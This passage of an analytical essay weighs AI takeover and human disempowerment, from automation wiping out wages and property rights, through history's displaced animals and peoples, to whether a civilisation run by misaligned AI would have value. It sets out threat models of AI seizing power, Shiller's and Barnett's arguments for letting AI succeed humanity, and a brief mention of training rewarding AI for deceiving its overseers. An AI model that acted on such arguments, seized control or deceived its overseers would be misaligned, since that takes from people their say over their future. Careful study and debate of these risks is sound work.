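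Stock ownership is also very unequal. Trammell and Patel report that the richest 1% of American households own 54% of the public stock that households hold, the next 9% own 39%, the next 40% own 6% and the bottom half own 1%. If humanity divided its tenfold income in the same way, the bottom half would average only 20% of today's output per person, and the next 40% would average 150%. Many people would have nothing, since 42% of Americans own no stocks.

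### How small owners could lose their share

Thomas Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and get better returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, when capital needed workers. Extra tools were of little use without extra people to use them, so as the rich accumulated capital, its returns fell and wages rose. This would no longer limit inequality once robots could use the tools.

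They expect the gap in returns to last too, because small investors can't buy into many of the fastest-growing companies. Privately held companies' share of American corporate capital has risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. If small owners' wealth grows two percentage points a year more slowly than everyone else's, their share of total wealth halves about every 35 years.

A person's share of total wealth can fall without making them poorer. Someone who earns a 20% return on their investments each year and spends half of it gets 10% richer every year, even if owners who save everything get richer much faster. People who keep spending more than their return will eventually run out of money. Today they can go back to work, but in a fully automated economy neither they nor their heirs could earn the money back. Trammell and Patel suggest that governments might need to limit how fast the poorest people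 can spend their capital.

Poor countries would have a similar problem. For about 75 years they have, on average, grown faster than rich ones by importing machines and methods that made their workers more productive. If labour is no longer useful, they can't catch up that way, and a government with little capital inside its borders has little to tax.

In Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht doubts that labour's share of income will fall to zero. He argues that such a fall would require either machines that can perfectly replace people or returns on capital that stay high enough to attract more saving forever. Scarce land could lower returns, and so could rapid progress, because a chip loses value when a better one comes out. Labour's share might therefore settle well above zero. If it fell from 60% to 30% while the economy grew tenfold, total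 wages would still be five times as high. Albrecht adds that taxing capital during this period would hurt workers by discouraging investment that raises their pay.

His reply gives a good reason not to treat the end of wages as inevitable, but it depends on people remaining useful enough to keep a large share of a growing economy. In Korinek and Suh's model, people are no longer that useful once machines can do every task.

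### Whether anyone would honour people's claims

Mowshowitz, in *Dos Capital*, accepts that Trammell and Patel's conclusion follows from their assumptions but thinks the assumptions are absurd. Trammell and Patel assume that people will remain the main owners of capital and that somebody will enforce people's property rights indefinitely. If the law let AI systems own capital, Mowshowitz expects the systems that invested for the highest returns to end up with almost all of it. AI systems might also respect one another's property but cooperate to take what people still had, just as wealthy groups without power have often had their property taken. Legal rights for AI might give it a reason to keep the peace, as Salib and Goldstein hope, but they would also allow it to become the main owner of capital.

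The difficulty is making the owners pay, but if people did keep control of taxation, Mowshowitz thinks supporting everyone would be easy. An economy 1,000 times larger than today's could give each person today's average output with 0.1% of its total, as long as basic necessities hadn't become much more expensive.

Trammell and Patel see an advantage for governments once labour is not needed, because democracies would no longer have to let people keep large incomes to encourage hard work. But owners could move their capital to countries with lower taxes. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, one raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. At a 5% return, it takes about a decade for the low-tax country to have twice as much capital. At 100%, it takes less than a year. The country that attracted the most capital might then become too strong for others to sanction.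 Mowshowitz thinks a worldwide tax is quite feasible if the main powers want one, but doubts that voters will be among those powers once they have neither economic nor military importance.

Trammell and Patel suggest that people might keep political power through their ability to destroy rather than produce, for instance if technology makes it easier to threaten others with a virus. They hope for a system that gives people enough of this power to demand a say without putting everyone in danger. But Mowshowitz agrees with Kulveit that such threats would stop working as people's share of the useful capacity for violence fell towards zero. It is also hard to see how a society could make such threats credible without someone eventually carrying one out.

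### Governments that live on oil and minerals

Countries that depend on natural resources are the closest existing test of whether a government looks after people whose work it doesn't need. In many of them, people are poor and badly governed, a pattern economists call the resource curse. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series, that a state funded by AI profits would neglect its citizens for similar reasons. Kulveit and colleagues also fear this.

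The Democratic Republic of Congo has untapped minerals worth over $24 trillion, but nearly three-quarters of its people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. Norway has put its oil money into a fund worth over $1.7 trillion, or more than $300,000 per person. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that these countries differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that good institutions explain the contrast. The objection is fair, since the Congo has also suffered from war and colonial rule.

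The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog make a closer comparison, between Oman and Equatorial Guinea. From 1995 to 2014, each country had slightly over $8,000 a year in resource income per person. Both were desperately poor in the 1970s, when the autocrats who still ruled them in 2014 took power. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money. So dependence on resources doesn't determine how a government treats its people.

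Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers spend more on welfare when they fear a revolt. If so, Oman doesn't show that rulers will be generous to people who have no power. Automated security forces could remove that fear, leaving people with less leverage than Omanis had.

Norway is a more hopeful case, because its voters had power before it found oil. It had been a stable democracy since 1905, with working courts, an effective civil service and a critical press. A 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. It therefore seems important to establish people's rights before AI replaces their work. Even so, Norway's government gets only about 30% of its revenue from oil and still needs its citizens to work and pay taxes. No country has yet tested whether democracy can survive when the government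 needs neither.

An AI economy could also have more to share than resource-rich states do. Oil runs out, and many of these states were never very rich per person. A much larger AI economy could support everyone with a tiny fraction of its output, so even a reluctant government or a few charitable owners might be enough. Equatorial Guinea's experience also suggests that a neglected population doesn't necessarily die out. Infant deaths there fell by more than half, though they remained very common.

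### When irrelevance could be comfortable

People could live well without wages if everyone, including those who owned nothing, had a secure claim to enough land and energy to live on. A basic income that kept pace with the average price of all goods might not cover a week's meals if food and energy became 100 times more expensive than other things. A right to a fixed amount of food and energy would keep its value no matter how much the machines' owners bid up prices. Humanity now uses very little energy compared with the sunlight Earth absorbs, so an industry spread across the planet could leave people that much while giving up only a small share of its own supply. Growing food would take considerably more land and sunlight than supplying that energy.

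People would keep an income and rights only if someone with power enforced their claim to them after they could no longer strike, fight or take their money elsewhere. The enforcer could be a democratic state that still controlled its automated army, or AI systems that wanted to protect people or relied on the same property laws as people did. A large economy would not be enough without such an enforcer, because an owner who won't give up 0.1% of a fortune today may be just as unwilling when the fortune is 1,000 times larger.

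The economic argument alone is a much better reason to fear mass poverty than extinction. Many people would become destitute if wages collapsed and those in power ignored anyone without capital. But humanity would go extinct this way only if every rich family, every functioning welfare state and every community living off its own land also lost its property.

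## What happened to animals and peoples that lost their dominance

Humans have not yet lost their dominance, so both sides argue from cases in which animals or people faced someone stronger. Bostrom pointed out in *Superintelligence* (2014) that the fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas. Pessimists take this as a warning, while optimists can answer that gorillas still exist. Horses, cattle, conquered peoples and deposed aristocrats appear in similar arguments, but they fared very differently.

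### Wild mammals

At least 351 mammal species have died out in the past 126,000 years, out of about 6,065 at the start. In *The past and future human impact on mammalian diversity*, Andermann, Faurby and colleagues (2020) tested what could explain the timing. A model that used only the size of the human population reproduced the losses with 96% accuracy. One that used only global temperature was 64% accurate, which wasn't significantly better than assuming a constant extinction rate. The researchers estimate that the current extinction rate is about 1,700 times the rate at the beginning of the period.

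About 94% of mammal species have survived the rise of humans so far, but the losses were uneven. Elephants and their relatives fell from 17 species to 2, while primates lost 23 of 430. The Caribbean lost about half of its 92 mammal species. Africa lost only 15 of 1,027, probably because its animals had evolved alongside human ancestors who hunted them. In Australia and the Americas, humans were an unfamiliar predator, and extinctions rose around the time they arrived.

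Extinctions may have slowed recently. Stolte (2025), in *Extinction rates have slowed across many plant and animal groups, study shows*, describes research by Kristen Saban and John Wiens on 912 plant and animal species that died out in the past 500 years. They found that extinctions peaked about a century ago, and Wiens gives conservation as one reason for the decline. This may be compatible with the mammal study, because that study's best model uses a single rate for the whole period since the rate last jumped, 120 to 180 years ago, so it might not show a recent fall.

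Saban and Wiens also found that past extinctions are a poor guide to which species are in danger now. Most past losses were on islands, where rats, pigs and goats brought by people often did the damage, whereas the main threat today is habitat destruction on the mainland. If past extinctions are a poor guide even to what happens to animals while humans remain dominant, they are a weak basis for predicting how AI would treat people.

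Counting extinct species also misses most of the harm. *The global biomass of mammals since 1850* (2025) estimates that the total weight of marine mammals has fallen by about 70% since the 1850s, while only about 2% of their species have died out. Industrial whaling would seem to have hardly mattered if it were judged by extinctions alone.

Wild mammals make up 5% of the weight of all mammals, humans 36%, and livestock and pets 59%, according to Our World in Data's *Almost all of the world's mammal biomass is humans and livestock* (2025). About 100,000 years ago, land mammals weighed roughly 120 million tonnes, and nearly all of them were wild. All mammals now weigh about 1,100 million tonnes, because fertiliser, fossil fuels and better crops make it possible to feed far more animals. Keeping wild land mammals at their original weight would have taken only 11% of today's total, but they make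 up about 2%.

This is a discouraging precedent for the hope that people could grow richer with a small share of a much larger economy. The figures for the distant past are rough, according to *Underrated past herbivore densities could lead to misoriented sustainability policies*, but wild mammals clearly declined. Humans hunted wild mammals or turned their habitat into farmland, and the animals had no legal claim to any of the growth that followed. People would start with such claims, which would help if somebody enforced them.

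The survival of most species is also weaker evidence of safety than it looks, because many wild animals live in deserts, mountains and deep water that people have never been able to use profitably. AI that could build industry anywhere would leave fewer such places.

### Horses, cattle and dogs

The United States had almost 26 million horses and mules in 1920. Cars and tractors took over their work, and by 1958 fewer than 3.4 million remained, a fall of 87%. Numbers have since partly recovered, to 6.65 million horses according to the American Horse Council's *Economic Impact Study* (2023). Americans keep them for practical purposes and pleasure.

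How complete the recovery looks depends on which horses are counted. *Less Horses*, a newspaper item from 1944, reports 21.4 million horses on farms in 1915, excluding mules. Today's 6.65 million is 31% of that, but it includes horses that don't live on farms. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) reports 3.6 million horses and ponies on farms in 2012, or 17% of the 1915 figure.

Horse numbers fell because horses became less useful, and people's affection for them had a lot to do with the recovery. The population shrank by a little over 5% a year between 1920 and 1958. Horses live for 20 to 30 years, so owners could have caused much of that decline just by breeding few replacements, though they also sold many horses for slaughter. Horses are a poor model for unemployed people, because owners decide how many foals are born, while people decide for themselves whether to have children. Unlike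 horses, some people also own shares in the machines that may replace them.

Cattle, by contrast, now make up 38% of the weight of all mammals, while the last known aurochs, their wild ancestor, died in Poland in 1627. Being useful to humans protected the line from extinction far better than living in the wild did. Poultry also outweigh wild birds, probably by more than two to one, though Our World in Data stresses that estimates for wild birds vary widely.

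Livestock are the clearest example of a population that is safe from extinction but lives badly. Farmers typically slaughter meat chickens at about six weeks old, and breeders have made the birds grow so fast that many have trouble walking. The industry has little reason to care about a chicken's welfare except where it affects the meat or where customers or the law require it. If these animals' lives contain more suffering than happiness, a total utilitarian would say that their growing numbers make matters worse.

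If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that AI would have no use for people, it is unlikely to keep them as livestock, but people also couldn't rely on being useful to avoid extinction.

Dogs are a more hopeful case. Together, dogs weigh about as much as all wild land mammals, and many live in comfort because people are fond of them. But people have bred pugs and bulldogs for their looks, giving them faces so flat that many struggle to breathe. Soares worries that an AI might similarly keep people around but alter them to suit its preferences.

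### Animals that people chose to protect

Some wild animals have recovered because people decided to spare them. The mountain gorillas of the Virunga mountains in central Africa numbered about 250 in 1981. After decades of work by rangers and vets, a census in 2015–16 found more than 600. A moratorium on commercial whaling began in 1986, and marine mammal populations have grown moderately in recent decades. Pimm and Gittleman (2026) conclude that conservation works, although it needs better data and more accountability.

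These cases support Christiano's view that a slight preference can save a species if saving it costs little. The gorillas live in a small area of forest, and by 1986 other oils had replaced whale oil for most purposes. Christiano and Greenblatt think a billionth of AI's resources might be enough for it to spare humanity. People already spend a much larger share of their resources on nature. The Paulson Institute estimated in a 2020 report that worldwide spending on conservation in 2019 was $124–143 billion, or roughly 0.15% of the world's economic output. But many species are still declining, because leaving them enough land would mean giving up far more than that in farming, timber and housing.

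If an AI could expand into other galaxies, protecting humans might take as small a share of its resources as protecting a few hundred gorillas takes of ours. If AI systems were competing for land on Earth, humans would be more like elephants, which lose habitat to farms even though people all over the world admire them.

### The peoples of the Americas after 1492

Estimates of how many people lived in the Americas before Columbus range from about 8 million to more than 100 million. In 2019, Koch and colleagues combined regional estimates to get a total of around 60 million, and estimated that the population had fallen by about 90% by 1600. Smallpox, measles and influenza probably killed the most people. Nobody in the Americas had been exposed to these diseases before, so whole communities fell ill at once and had no one left to fetch water or plant crops. War, forced labour and hunger made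 the epidemics deadlier, and historians still disagree about how much each contributed.

AI systems don't carry infections, so deaths from disease are a poor guide to what would happen to people under AI, unless an AI deliberately made a disease. The struggle over land is more relevant. In California, the Indigenous population fell from about 150,000 in 1846 to 30,000 in 1870, according to the historian Benjamin Madley. Disease and starvation killed many, but so did settlers who wanted the land and militias the state paid to hunt Indigenous people.

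The fate of conquered peoples also seems to have depended on whether the newcomers wanted their labour or their land. The Spanish forced Andean villagers to work in the silver mines at Potosí, where many died, but Spain's income depended on villages that could keep sending workers. Settlers in much of North America wanted the land without its inhabitants. Indigenous people are now a large part of the population in Bolivia, Peru and Guatemala and a small minority in the United States. But the Andes and Central America had far more people to begin with, so the demand for labour explains at most part of the difference.

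Sympathy among the conquerors gave Indigenous peoples only limited protection. In 1542, after lobbying by the friar Bartolomé de las Casas, the Spanish Crown issued the New Laws to restrict the colonists' power over Indigenous labour. Colonists in Peru revolted, the Crown withdrew one of the central provisions, and the rebels killed the viceroy sent to enforce the laws. Those who wanted to protect Indigenous communities had to do so from across an ocean, against colonists who lived nearby and profited from Indigenous labour. A few AI systems that cared about humans could face the same difficulty if other systems controlled the land and factories.

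Many Indigenous peoples survived and later recovered. The United States counted about 240,000 Native Americans in 1900. In its 2020 census, 9.7 million people identified as American Indian or Alaska Native, 3.7 million of them solely so. Part of the increase comes from changes in how people identify themselves. The World Bank estimated that about 42 million Indigenous people lived in Latin America in 2010. The Indigenous population of the Americas may now be close to the middle estimates for 1492, but it is only about 5% of the total population there.

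Some peoples didn't recover. The last known member of the Beothuk of Newfoundland died in 1829. Humanity is more widely scattered than the Beothuk were, which makes it harder to wipe out, but its survivors would have no neighbouring people to take them in.

The peoples who survived mostly lost control of their land and government, and in many countries they remain poorer than their neighbours. Their recovery also relied on things humans share. They could marry the newcomers, become citizens, and eventually vote and sue in the same courts. People couldn't marry into an AI society, though they might share courts with AIs, as Hanson hopes.

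### Rulers who lost power

Former ruling classes are a better comparison in one respect, because they started with power and property, as humanity does now. Some kept much of what they had. Japan's new government abolished the domains of more than 250 feudal lords in 1871, but paid the lords an income and later gave them government bonds. Many stayed rich and joined a new peerage. Ordinary samurai got much less, and some rebelled. White South Africans gave up their monopoly on political power in 1994. A government audit in 2017 found that they still owned 72% of the farmland held by individuals, though they made up about 8% of the population.

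Other dominant groups lost their property or their lives. In 1804 Haiti's first ruler, Jean-Jacques Dessalines, ordered the killing of most of the remaining French colonists. The Bolsheviks seized the Russian nobility's land and, in 1918, shot the former tsar and his family. During China's land reform in the late 1940s and early 1950s, villagers and officials killed between several hundred thousand and several million landlords, according to historians' estimates.

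The people who took over in Japan were mostly samurai and wanted the lords to give up power without a fight. White South Africans negotiated while they still commanded the army and ran most large businesses, and the incoming government wanted to keep their investment. In Haiti, Russia and China, the new rulers had won a war, and taking the old rulers' property was one of their aims. These examples are too few to estimate a probability from, but they suggest that a ruling class does better if it makes a deal while it can still offer or threaten something.

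Even the former rulers who fared well may have had an advantage that humanity would lack. They could still work, teach or command troops about as well as the people who replaced them, so the new rulers had some use for them. No deposed aristocracy lost all such usefulness, so these cases don't show whether a deal would hold if humans did.

### Whether AI would behave like human conquerors

Chimpanzees and the other animals that humans displaced didn't design humans. They couldn't choose what early humans learned, test them for kindness or discard the aggressive ones. AI developers can do all of this with their systems, and they train them on an enormous amount of human writing, including laws, moral arguments and stories about friendship.

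However, shared ideas are a weak protection by themselves. The Spanish conquerors belonged to the same species as the people they conquered, and were taught as Christians to love their neighbours. People have also written about conquest and slavery, often with approval. The outcome depends on which parts of human writing an AI comes to act on, and Christiano's evidence suggests that developers can't yet control this reliably.

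Dog breeding shows that selecting for friendliness can work. Over thousands of years, people turned wolves into animals that generally like human company, without understanding genes or brains. But dogs never became more powerful than their owners, who could keep removing the ones that bit people. No one has seen how friendly dogs would behave if they controlled the food.

### Turning comparisons into probabilities

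Zach Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* tried to derive numerical estimates from comparisons like these. The essay won a second prize in Open Philanthropy's 2023 AI Worldviews Contest. It uses reference classes, which are sets of past events that resemble the one in question. To predict whether a new restaurant will fail, for example, a forecaster might start with the share of new restaurants that do, then adjust for what is special about this one.

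Freitas-Groff considered several classes that the arrival of AI more capable than humans might belong to: the emergence of a more intelligent species, other threats of human extinction such as asteroids, the growth of governments and companies, earlier inventions, the record of existing AI systems, and defects in products such as cars and drugs. He gave the species comparison the most weight, followed by other extinction threats, and reduced the weight of estimates that largely repeated one another.

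His estimates of the chance of human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, with averages between about 0.03% and 4%. He also estimated that AI would control 5% to 60% of the resources now available to humans, with averages of about 16–26%.

The choice of class explains most of this spread. His species comparison begins with the megafauna, the large animals that humans encountered as they spread around the world, about half of which died out. But humans aren't the only intelligent animals, and he knew of no other great ape that had driven another species to extinction. If AI resembles a randomly chosen great ape, the expected loss is divided by eight, the number of living great ape species. If it resembles a randomly chosen primate, the loss is divided by about 450.

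| Loss after humans arrived | If AI is like humans | If AI is like an average great ape | If AI is like an average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Megafauna species** | 50% | 6.3% | 0.11% |
| **Megafauna genera** | 67% | 17% | 0.9% |
| **All mammal species, projected over 100 years** | 16% | 2% | 0.04% |

The figures in the second row fall more slowly because there are only four genera (groups of closely related species) of great ape and 72 of primate. Whether we count species or genera can therefore change the answer eightfold, and which animals we count as intelligent can change it several hundredfold. If humans are dangerous because of abilities that gorillas lack, such as building cities and farming other species, dividing by eight makes little sense, since AI that could replace humans as the main force would have that kind of ability too.

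The answer depends just as much on which animals humans are compared to. Humans could be like the megafauna, half of which died out, or like primates, which have lost about 5% of their species. They could also be like rats and crows, which are adaptable, live almost everywhere and have done well under human rule.

Earlier inventions raise a similar problem. Freitas-Groff starts with an even chance that a threatening invention causes extinction, then lowers it for each past invention that didn't. After *n* such inventions, the estimate is

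1 / (2 + 2*n*).

Counting nine broad categories of threatening invention gives an estimate of 5%, while counting about 80 separate inventions gives 0.6%, even though the historical facts are the same. The list of past inventions would also contain no extinctions however dangerous the inventions had been, because nobody would have survived to record one.

For extinction within 50 years, the choice of averaging method alone changes the result more than a hundredfold. His weighted arithmetic mean is 3.75%, but his geometric mean, which gives very small probabilities more influence, is 0.03%. He calls the exercise rough and intends it as a starting point for people to adjust, for example downwards because humans get to design AI, or upwards because AI could be far more intelligent than any animal.

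One adjustment is for speed. Humans wiped out an estimated 62–80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where they arrived suddenly, against 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had longer to adapt. Freitas-Groff sees a parallel with worries about very rapid AI progress. People could adapt through laws and technology much faster than elephants can through evolution, but would still need time.

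He was surprised by how far the expected share of AI control exceeded the chance of extinction. Expected control is about four times as high when both are arithmetic means, and about 800 times as high when both are geometric means. The two are different kinds of quantity, since an expected share of 16% could mean a 16% chance that AI controls everything or a certainty that it controls 16%. But it makes sense that expected control is higher, because humans and their organisations have taken over a great deal without killing everyone they took it from, and inventions have often transformed the world without ending it.

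Freitas-Groff also considered using the disappearance of Indigenous cultures as evidence, including a forecast that 90% of minority languages will die out. He left it out because much of it reflects assimilation rather than death. Leaving it out is reasonable for estimating extinction, but it excludes one of the best-documented examples of people who survived but lost control of their future. He acknowledges that permanent disempowerment could be much more likely than extinction and nearly as bad for humanity's potential.

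His figure for AI control doesn't show how people would live under it. Some of the estimates behind it measure how much work machines could do, or the share of the economy that governments and companies handle. The figure would therefore rise just as much if AI did most of the work for human owners as it would if AI had shut the owners out.

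## Whether a civilisation run by AI would have value of its own

Under total utilitarianism, almost everything depends on *v*, the share of the stars' possible value that AI would create, but the values of *v* used so far were only illustrations. To judge how bad losing control would be, a total utilitarian needs realistic estimates of *v* and of *u*, the share humans would create with the same stars if they stayed in charge. The loss is *u* − *v*, which is negative, meaning a gain, if AI would do better than humans.

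### Welcoming successors and predicting them

Some writers hope AI will replace humanity, and some think it will do so whatever people want. Whether this would be good is a separate question from whether it will happen. Nobody has ever escaped death, but that doesn't make death good, and an AI successor could be good even if nobody ever builds one.

The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) that robots would outgrow their makers. He thought of them as humanity's offspring, who would leave to seek their fortunes while their elderly parents faded away. He later wrote that people should give these descendants every advantage and bow out when they had nothing left to contribute.

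Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from reward, argues mainly that succession by AI is inevitable. He told Dwarkesh Patel in 2025 that no government or organisation can decide for all of humanity, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, that they won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain power over time. The last step is doubtful, since the cleverest people don't run most countries today. Even if every step is right, the argument gives no reason to expect the successors' lives to go well. Sutton also said that people could choose whether to see such beings as children to be proud of or as strangers to fear, but their choice wouldn't change *v*.

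Dan Faggella, founder of the AI research firm Emerj, wants people to build a "worthy successor", an intelligence so capable and morally valuable that they would gladly let it determine the future of life in their place. He thinks it would have to be conscious and keep creating new kinds of value. He doubts that companies racing one another will build one, so he favours international coordination. Hoping for a successor can therefore be a reason to slow down AI development.

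People could also create successors without being replaced by them, and Danaher's argument for creating them doesn't require replacement. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, he argues that human lives would be more meaningful if humanlike lives continued after them, and that artificial offspring could provide this.

### Shiller's case for stepping aside

The philosopher Derek Shiller (2017), in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, does argue that humanity should disappear:

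1. People will be able to create artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, including consciousness.
2. They will be able to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody can satisfy.
3. People should greatly improve the lives of future generations if they can do so at a comparatively small cost to themselves, even if this changes who will exist.
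4. The land, energy and materials that support human lives could support better artificial ones.
5. So humanity should engineer its own extinction and leave its resources to artificial beings.

He defends the third step by comparing it with the widely accepted view that it's wrong to enrich ourselves now by making the distant future much worse. He sees no good reason to accept that view while denying that we have some reason to make the distant future much better. The extinction he has in mind would be voluntary and gradual, with each generation perhaps much smaller than the last. Nobody would have to die early, and anyone who wanted natural children could have them. He calls it the good and decent thing to do but leaves open whether it is a duty.

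Shiller answers three possible objections. The first is that struggle and imperfection make life richer. Shiller replies that designers could give artificial beings the ideal amount of both, which humans are unlikely to have by luck. The second is that medicine could perfect humans. Shiller replies that they would still need farmland and living space, and that redesigning an evolved body is probably harder than starting from scratch. The third is that humans add to the world's diversity. Shiller replies that artificial beings could add more, and that a few small human communities would be enough to preserve the species.

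That last concession weakens his conclusion once a civilisation can leave Earth. Shiller writes about the planet's resources, where every farm takes up space that artificial beings could use. If those beings could settle other stars, they would lose almost nothing by leaving the Sun to humanity. A total utilitarian who accepted all his premises would then have a strong reason to create happy artificial beings but almost no reason to end humanity.

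His first two premises also assume that the designers get exactly what they want. That assumption makes *v* high, so the argument doesn't apply to AI that took over because its designers had failed. Shiller accepts that it is very reasonable to doubt whether anyone could know that an artificial mind was conscious. That doubt matters a lot when the proposal is extinction, because if machines that felt nothing replaced humanity, nobody would be left to notice the mistake.

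### Barnett's case that misaligned AI might do as well

Matthew Barnett thinks *v* could be about as high as *u* even if developers fail to give AI the goals they intended. He argues in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that, because total utilitarianism doesn't favour human goals, aligning AI with human preferences would raise total welfare only if aligned AI were more likely to be conscious or to create conscious beings.

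He thinks a machine that wants to make paperclips might enjoy making them, just as a person might enjoy owning a luxury watch. He also doesn't expect AI's goals to be as random as paperclips, because AI that learns from human writing will pick up many human ideas about what is valuable, whether or not it ends up aligned.

Humans are not very utilitarian. Few of them want to fill the universe with happy beings for its own sake, and they create other conscious creatures mostly for food. Many would rather leave nature alone than use it to support more minds. Barnett expects that if humans kept control, they would spend most of their wealth on themselves and their families. Companies would then make AI workers conscious or unconscious, whichever was cheaper, much as they would in a world run by AI. He concludes that alignment could raise or lower total welfare, and he sees no strong reason to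 think it is more likely to raise it.

In *Matthew Barnett's Shortform*, Barnett calls the effort to put human values ahead of AI values largely arbitrary from an impartial point of view. He compares misaligned AI with human children, who also grow up to control part of the future without sharing all their parents' values. He still wants developers to align AI, because alignment would make existing people better off.

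Christiano questioned this comparison in a 2018 essay on when misaligned AI would be morally valuable. He thought AI might just as easily resemble a corporation. An automated PepsiCo that spread through the universe maximising profit, or some distorted goal derived from it, might have moral value, but it isn't obvious that it would. He didn't think either comparison was accurate enough to settle the matter.

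### Value on purpose and value as a by-product

Greenblatt replied that Barnett's post mostly missed the considerations that matter to someone who cares about total welfare. He expects almost all the value in the future to come from beings who deliberately try to create it, and very little from beings who happen to enjoy their work or their possessions.

An example shows how large the difference could be. Suppose humans spent a tenth of their computing power on making lives as good as possible, and every other use of it produced one hundredth as much value per unit. They would achieve

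0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109,

or about 11% of the maximum. An AI civilisation that never tried to create good lives would get only the by-product, which is 1%. Even an AI that devoted all its resources to what it considered good experiences might do no better, because Greenblatt thinks two civilisations' ideas of a good experience could easily differ a hundredfold in value.

He argues that a tenth is plausible because people who want to create good lives could trade with others. Most people may compete for status by buying beautiful land on Earth or the most impressive stars, and they might sell computing power cheaply to the minority who want to create good lives. People would also live longer, become wiser and have time to reconsider their values. He expects thoughtful people to converge towards something like his own values, and AI to converge with them less.

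Barnett answered that pleasure counts equally whether someone gives it to themselves or to others. A world where huge numbers of AI systems pursued their own happiness could therefore contain more welfare than one where ten billion humans became extremely rich. Greenblatt thinks such selfish beings would be too few to matter unless somebody chose to create more of them. He also expects current training to give AI preferences about what happens in the world, with no particular interest in its own feelings.

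Another commenter defended human control with a toy model. Suppose there are a million possible value systems, and humans and AI each hold a random 1,000 of them, except that the human selection certainly includes yours. If every system in a selection gets equal resources, your values get a thousandth of the universe under human control. Under AI control, they have a one in a thousand chance of getting a thousandth, which is a millionth on average. Human control is therefore 1,000 times better by your values, even though AI's values are no stranger than those of other humans. The model assumes that value systems similar to yours produce nothing you value. If similar systems create similar amounts of welfare, as Barnett would expect, the gap is much smaller.

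Barnett's and Greenblatt's estimates are closer than their arguments suggest. In another exchange, Greenblatt guessed that AI that had taken over would achieve 10–30% of the value of human control. Barnett put the value of building misaligned AI immediately at 15% of the value of building aligned AI immediately. But that figure reflects his own values, which give special importance to people alive today and their communities, so it isn't an estimate of total welfare.

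Greenblatt and Barnett disagree, among other things, about what a takeover would show about an AI's values. Greenblatt would rather leave the universe to aliens, or to dogs made as intelligent as people, than to AI that had seized power, because he thinks the seizure would be strong evidence that its developers had failed to give it good values. He also worries that training might reward AI for tricking its overseers. Barnett replied that evolution and social life reward deception in humans too, and that AI, unlike aliens, would have learned from human writing.

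Neither claims much precision. Greenblatt said he had spent perhaps one working day on the question, and that the people whose judgement he would trust had probably spent a combined total of less than three years of full-time work on it.

### Which AI Christiano would accept

Christiano calls an AI a "good successor" if he would rather give it control than take a 90% chance of aligned AI and a 10% chance of extinction. If extinction counts as zero, this means *v* must be at least nine-tenths of *u*.

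Christiano thinks at least some misaligned AIs would qualify. His example, which he admits is wildly impractical, is a simulation of Earth in which intelligent life evolves and builds a civilisation, whose creators then show it the real world and hand over control. If the simulated beings came from the same range of possible civilisations as humans, he sees little reason to think they would make worse use of the universe than humans would. If every civilisation did this, they would trade places, and none would have to risk extinction by trying to align an AI.

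Selfish civilisations could exploit such an arrangement by accepting control of other worlds and never giving up their own. The creators would therefore have to test the simulated beings and release only those that would do the same for others. Commenters pointed out that this would be hard, because the creators would have to predict the politics of an alien species, including how it would judge its own simulations.

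The example shows that an AI civilisation can be valuable even if humans don't share the AI's goals, but we can learn little from it about AI that companies train to be useful. Christiano roughly guessed that letting misaligned AI flourish on its own terms would recover 25% of the value lost by failing to align it. He added that further thought could change his estimate to zero or above 90%. So he argues that a good successor is possible, but he expects most of the value to be lost and would much rather build aligned AI.

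### Whether anyone would be there to benefit

If welfare requires conscious experience, *v* is zero in a universe of machines that feel nothing. Barnett thinks that outcome is unlikely. Octopuses and humans both seem to be conscious, although their last common ancestor was a primitive flatworm that lived more than 530 million years ago. If consciousness evolved separately in such different brains, it may not be rare. Many leading theories also explain consciousness by how a mind processes information, and a machine could process information in the same way.

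The neuroscientist Anil Seth argued in 2025 that consciousness may depend on being alive, and therefore on processes such as metabolism that computers lack. In 2026, Shiller and several colleagues published a model that combined evidence under many competing theories of consciousness. They found that the evidence weighed against the language models of 2024 being conscious, though not decisively. Neither is much evidence about whether the machines that might run a galaxy would be conscious, because those machines could be very different from today's models.

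Doubt about machine consciousness also affects *u*. A human-led civilisation that wanted as much welfare as possible would probably run most of its people on computers. If Seth is right, neither civilisation could create welfare that way. Humans could still settle other planets with biological people, and so could AI if it wanted conscious beings to exist. The doubt is therefore a much weaker reason to favour human control than it would be if humanity's future were purely biological.

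The value of a civilisation run by AI depends mostly on whether the AI would try to create good lives. In the discussion of his essay, Christiano said that an AI's preferences matter far more than its experiences. An AI with no feelings would produce a very high *v* if it wanted to fill the universe with happy beings. If a conscious AI wanted only to fill the universe with paperclips, it might be the only being that enjoyed them.

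Preference utilitarians count satisfied wishes instead of pleasant experiences, so on their view *v* might be high even if machines felt nothing. They would still need to know how many beings had wishes and how much each wish counted. One AI that got everything it wanted wouldn't necessarily create more value than a trillion beings that got everything they wanted.

### Suffering, and what people would owe AI

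A conscious workforce might suffer. A commenter on Christiano's essay explained how an AI's indifference alone could cause this. Pain evolved because it helps control behaviour, so an AI designing robots or software assistants might find feelings like pain an efficient way to control them. Humans have some natural sympathy for one another, but an all-powerful AI might have no reason to feel any for its tools. The simpler a mind can be and still suffer, the more likely such an AI would be to create enormous numbers of suffering minds unintentionally.

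A small amount of suffering could outweigh a larger amount of happiness. In *Better Futures* (2025), MacAskill gives suffering about four to ten times as much weight as happiness, to allow for uncertainty about which moral theory is right. If an AI civilisation created happiness equal to 0.05 of the maximum and suffering equal to 0.01, *v* would be 0.05 − 4 × 0.01 = 0.01 with a weight of four. With a weight of ten, it would be −0.05, which is worse than an empty universe.

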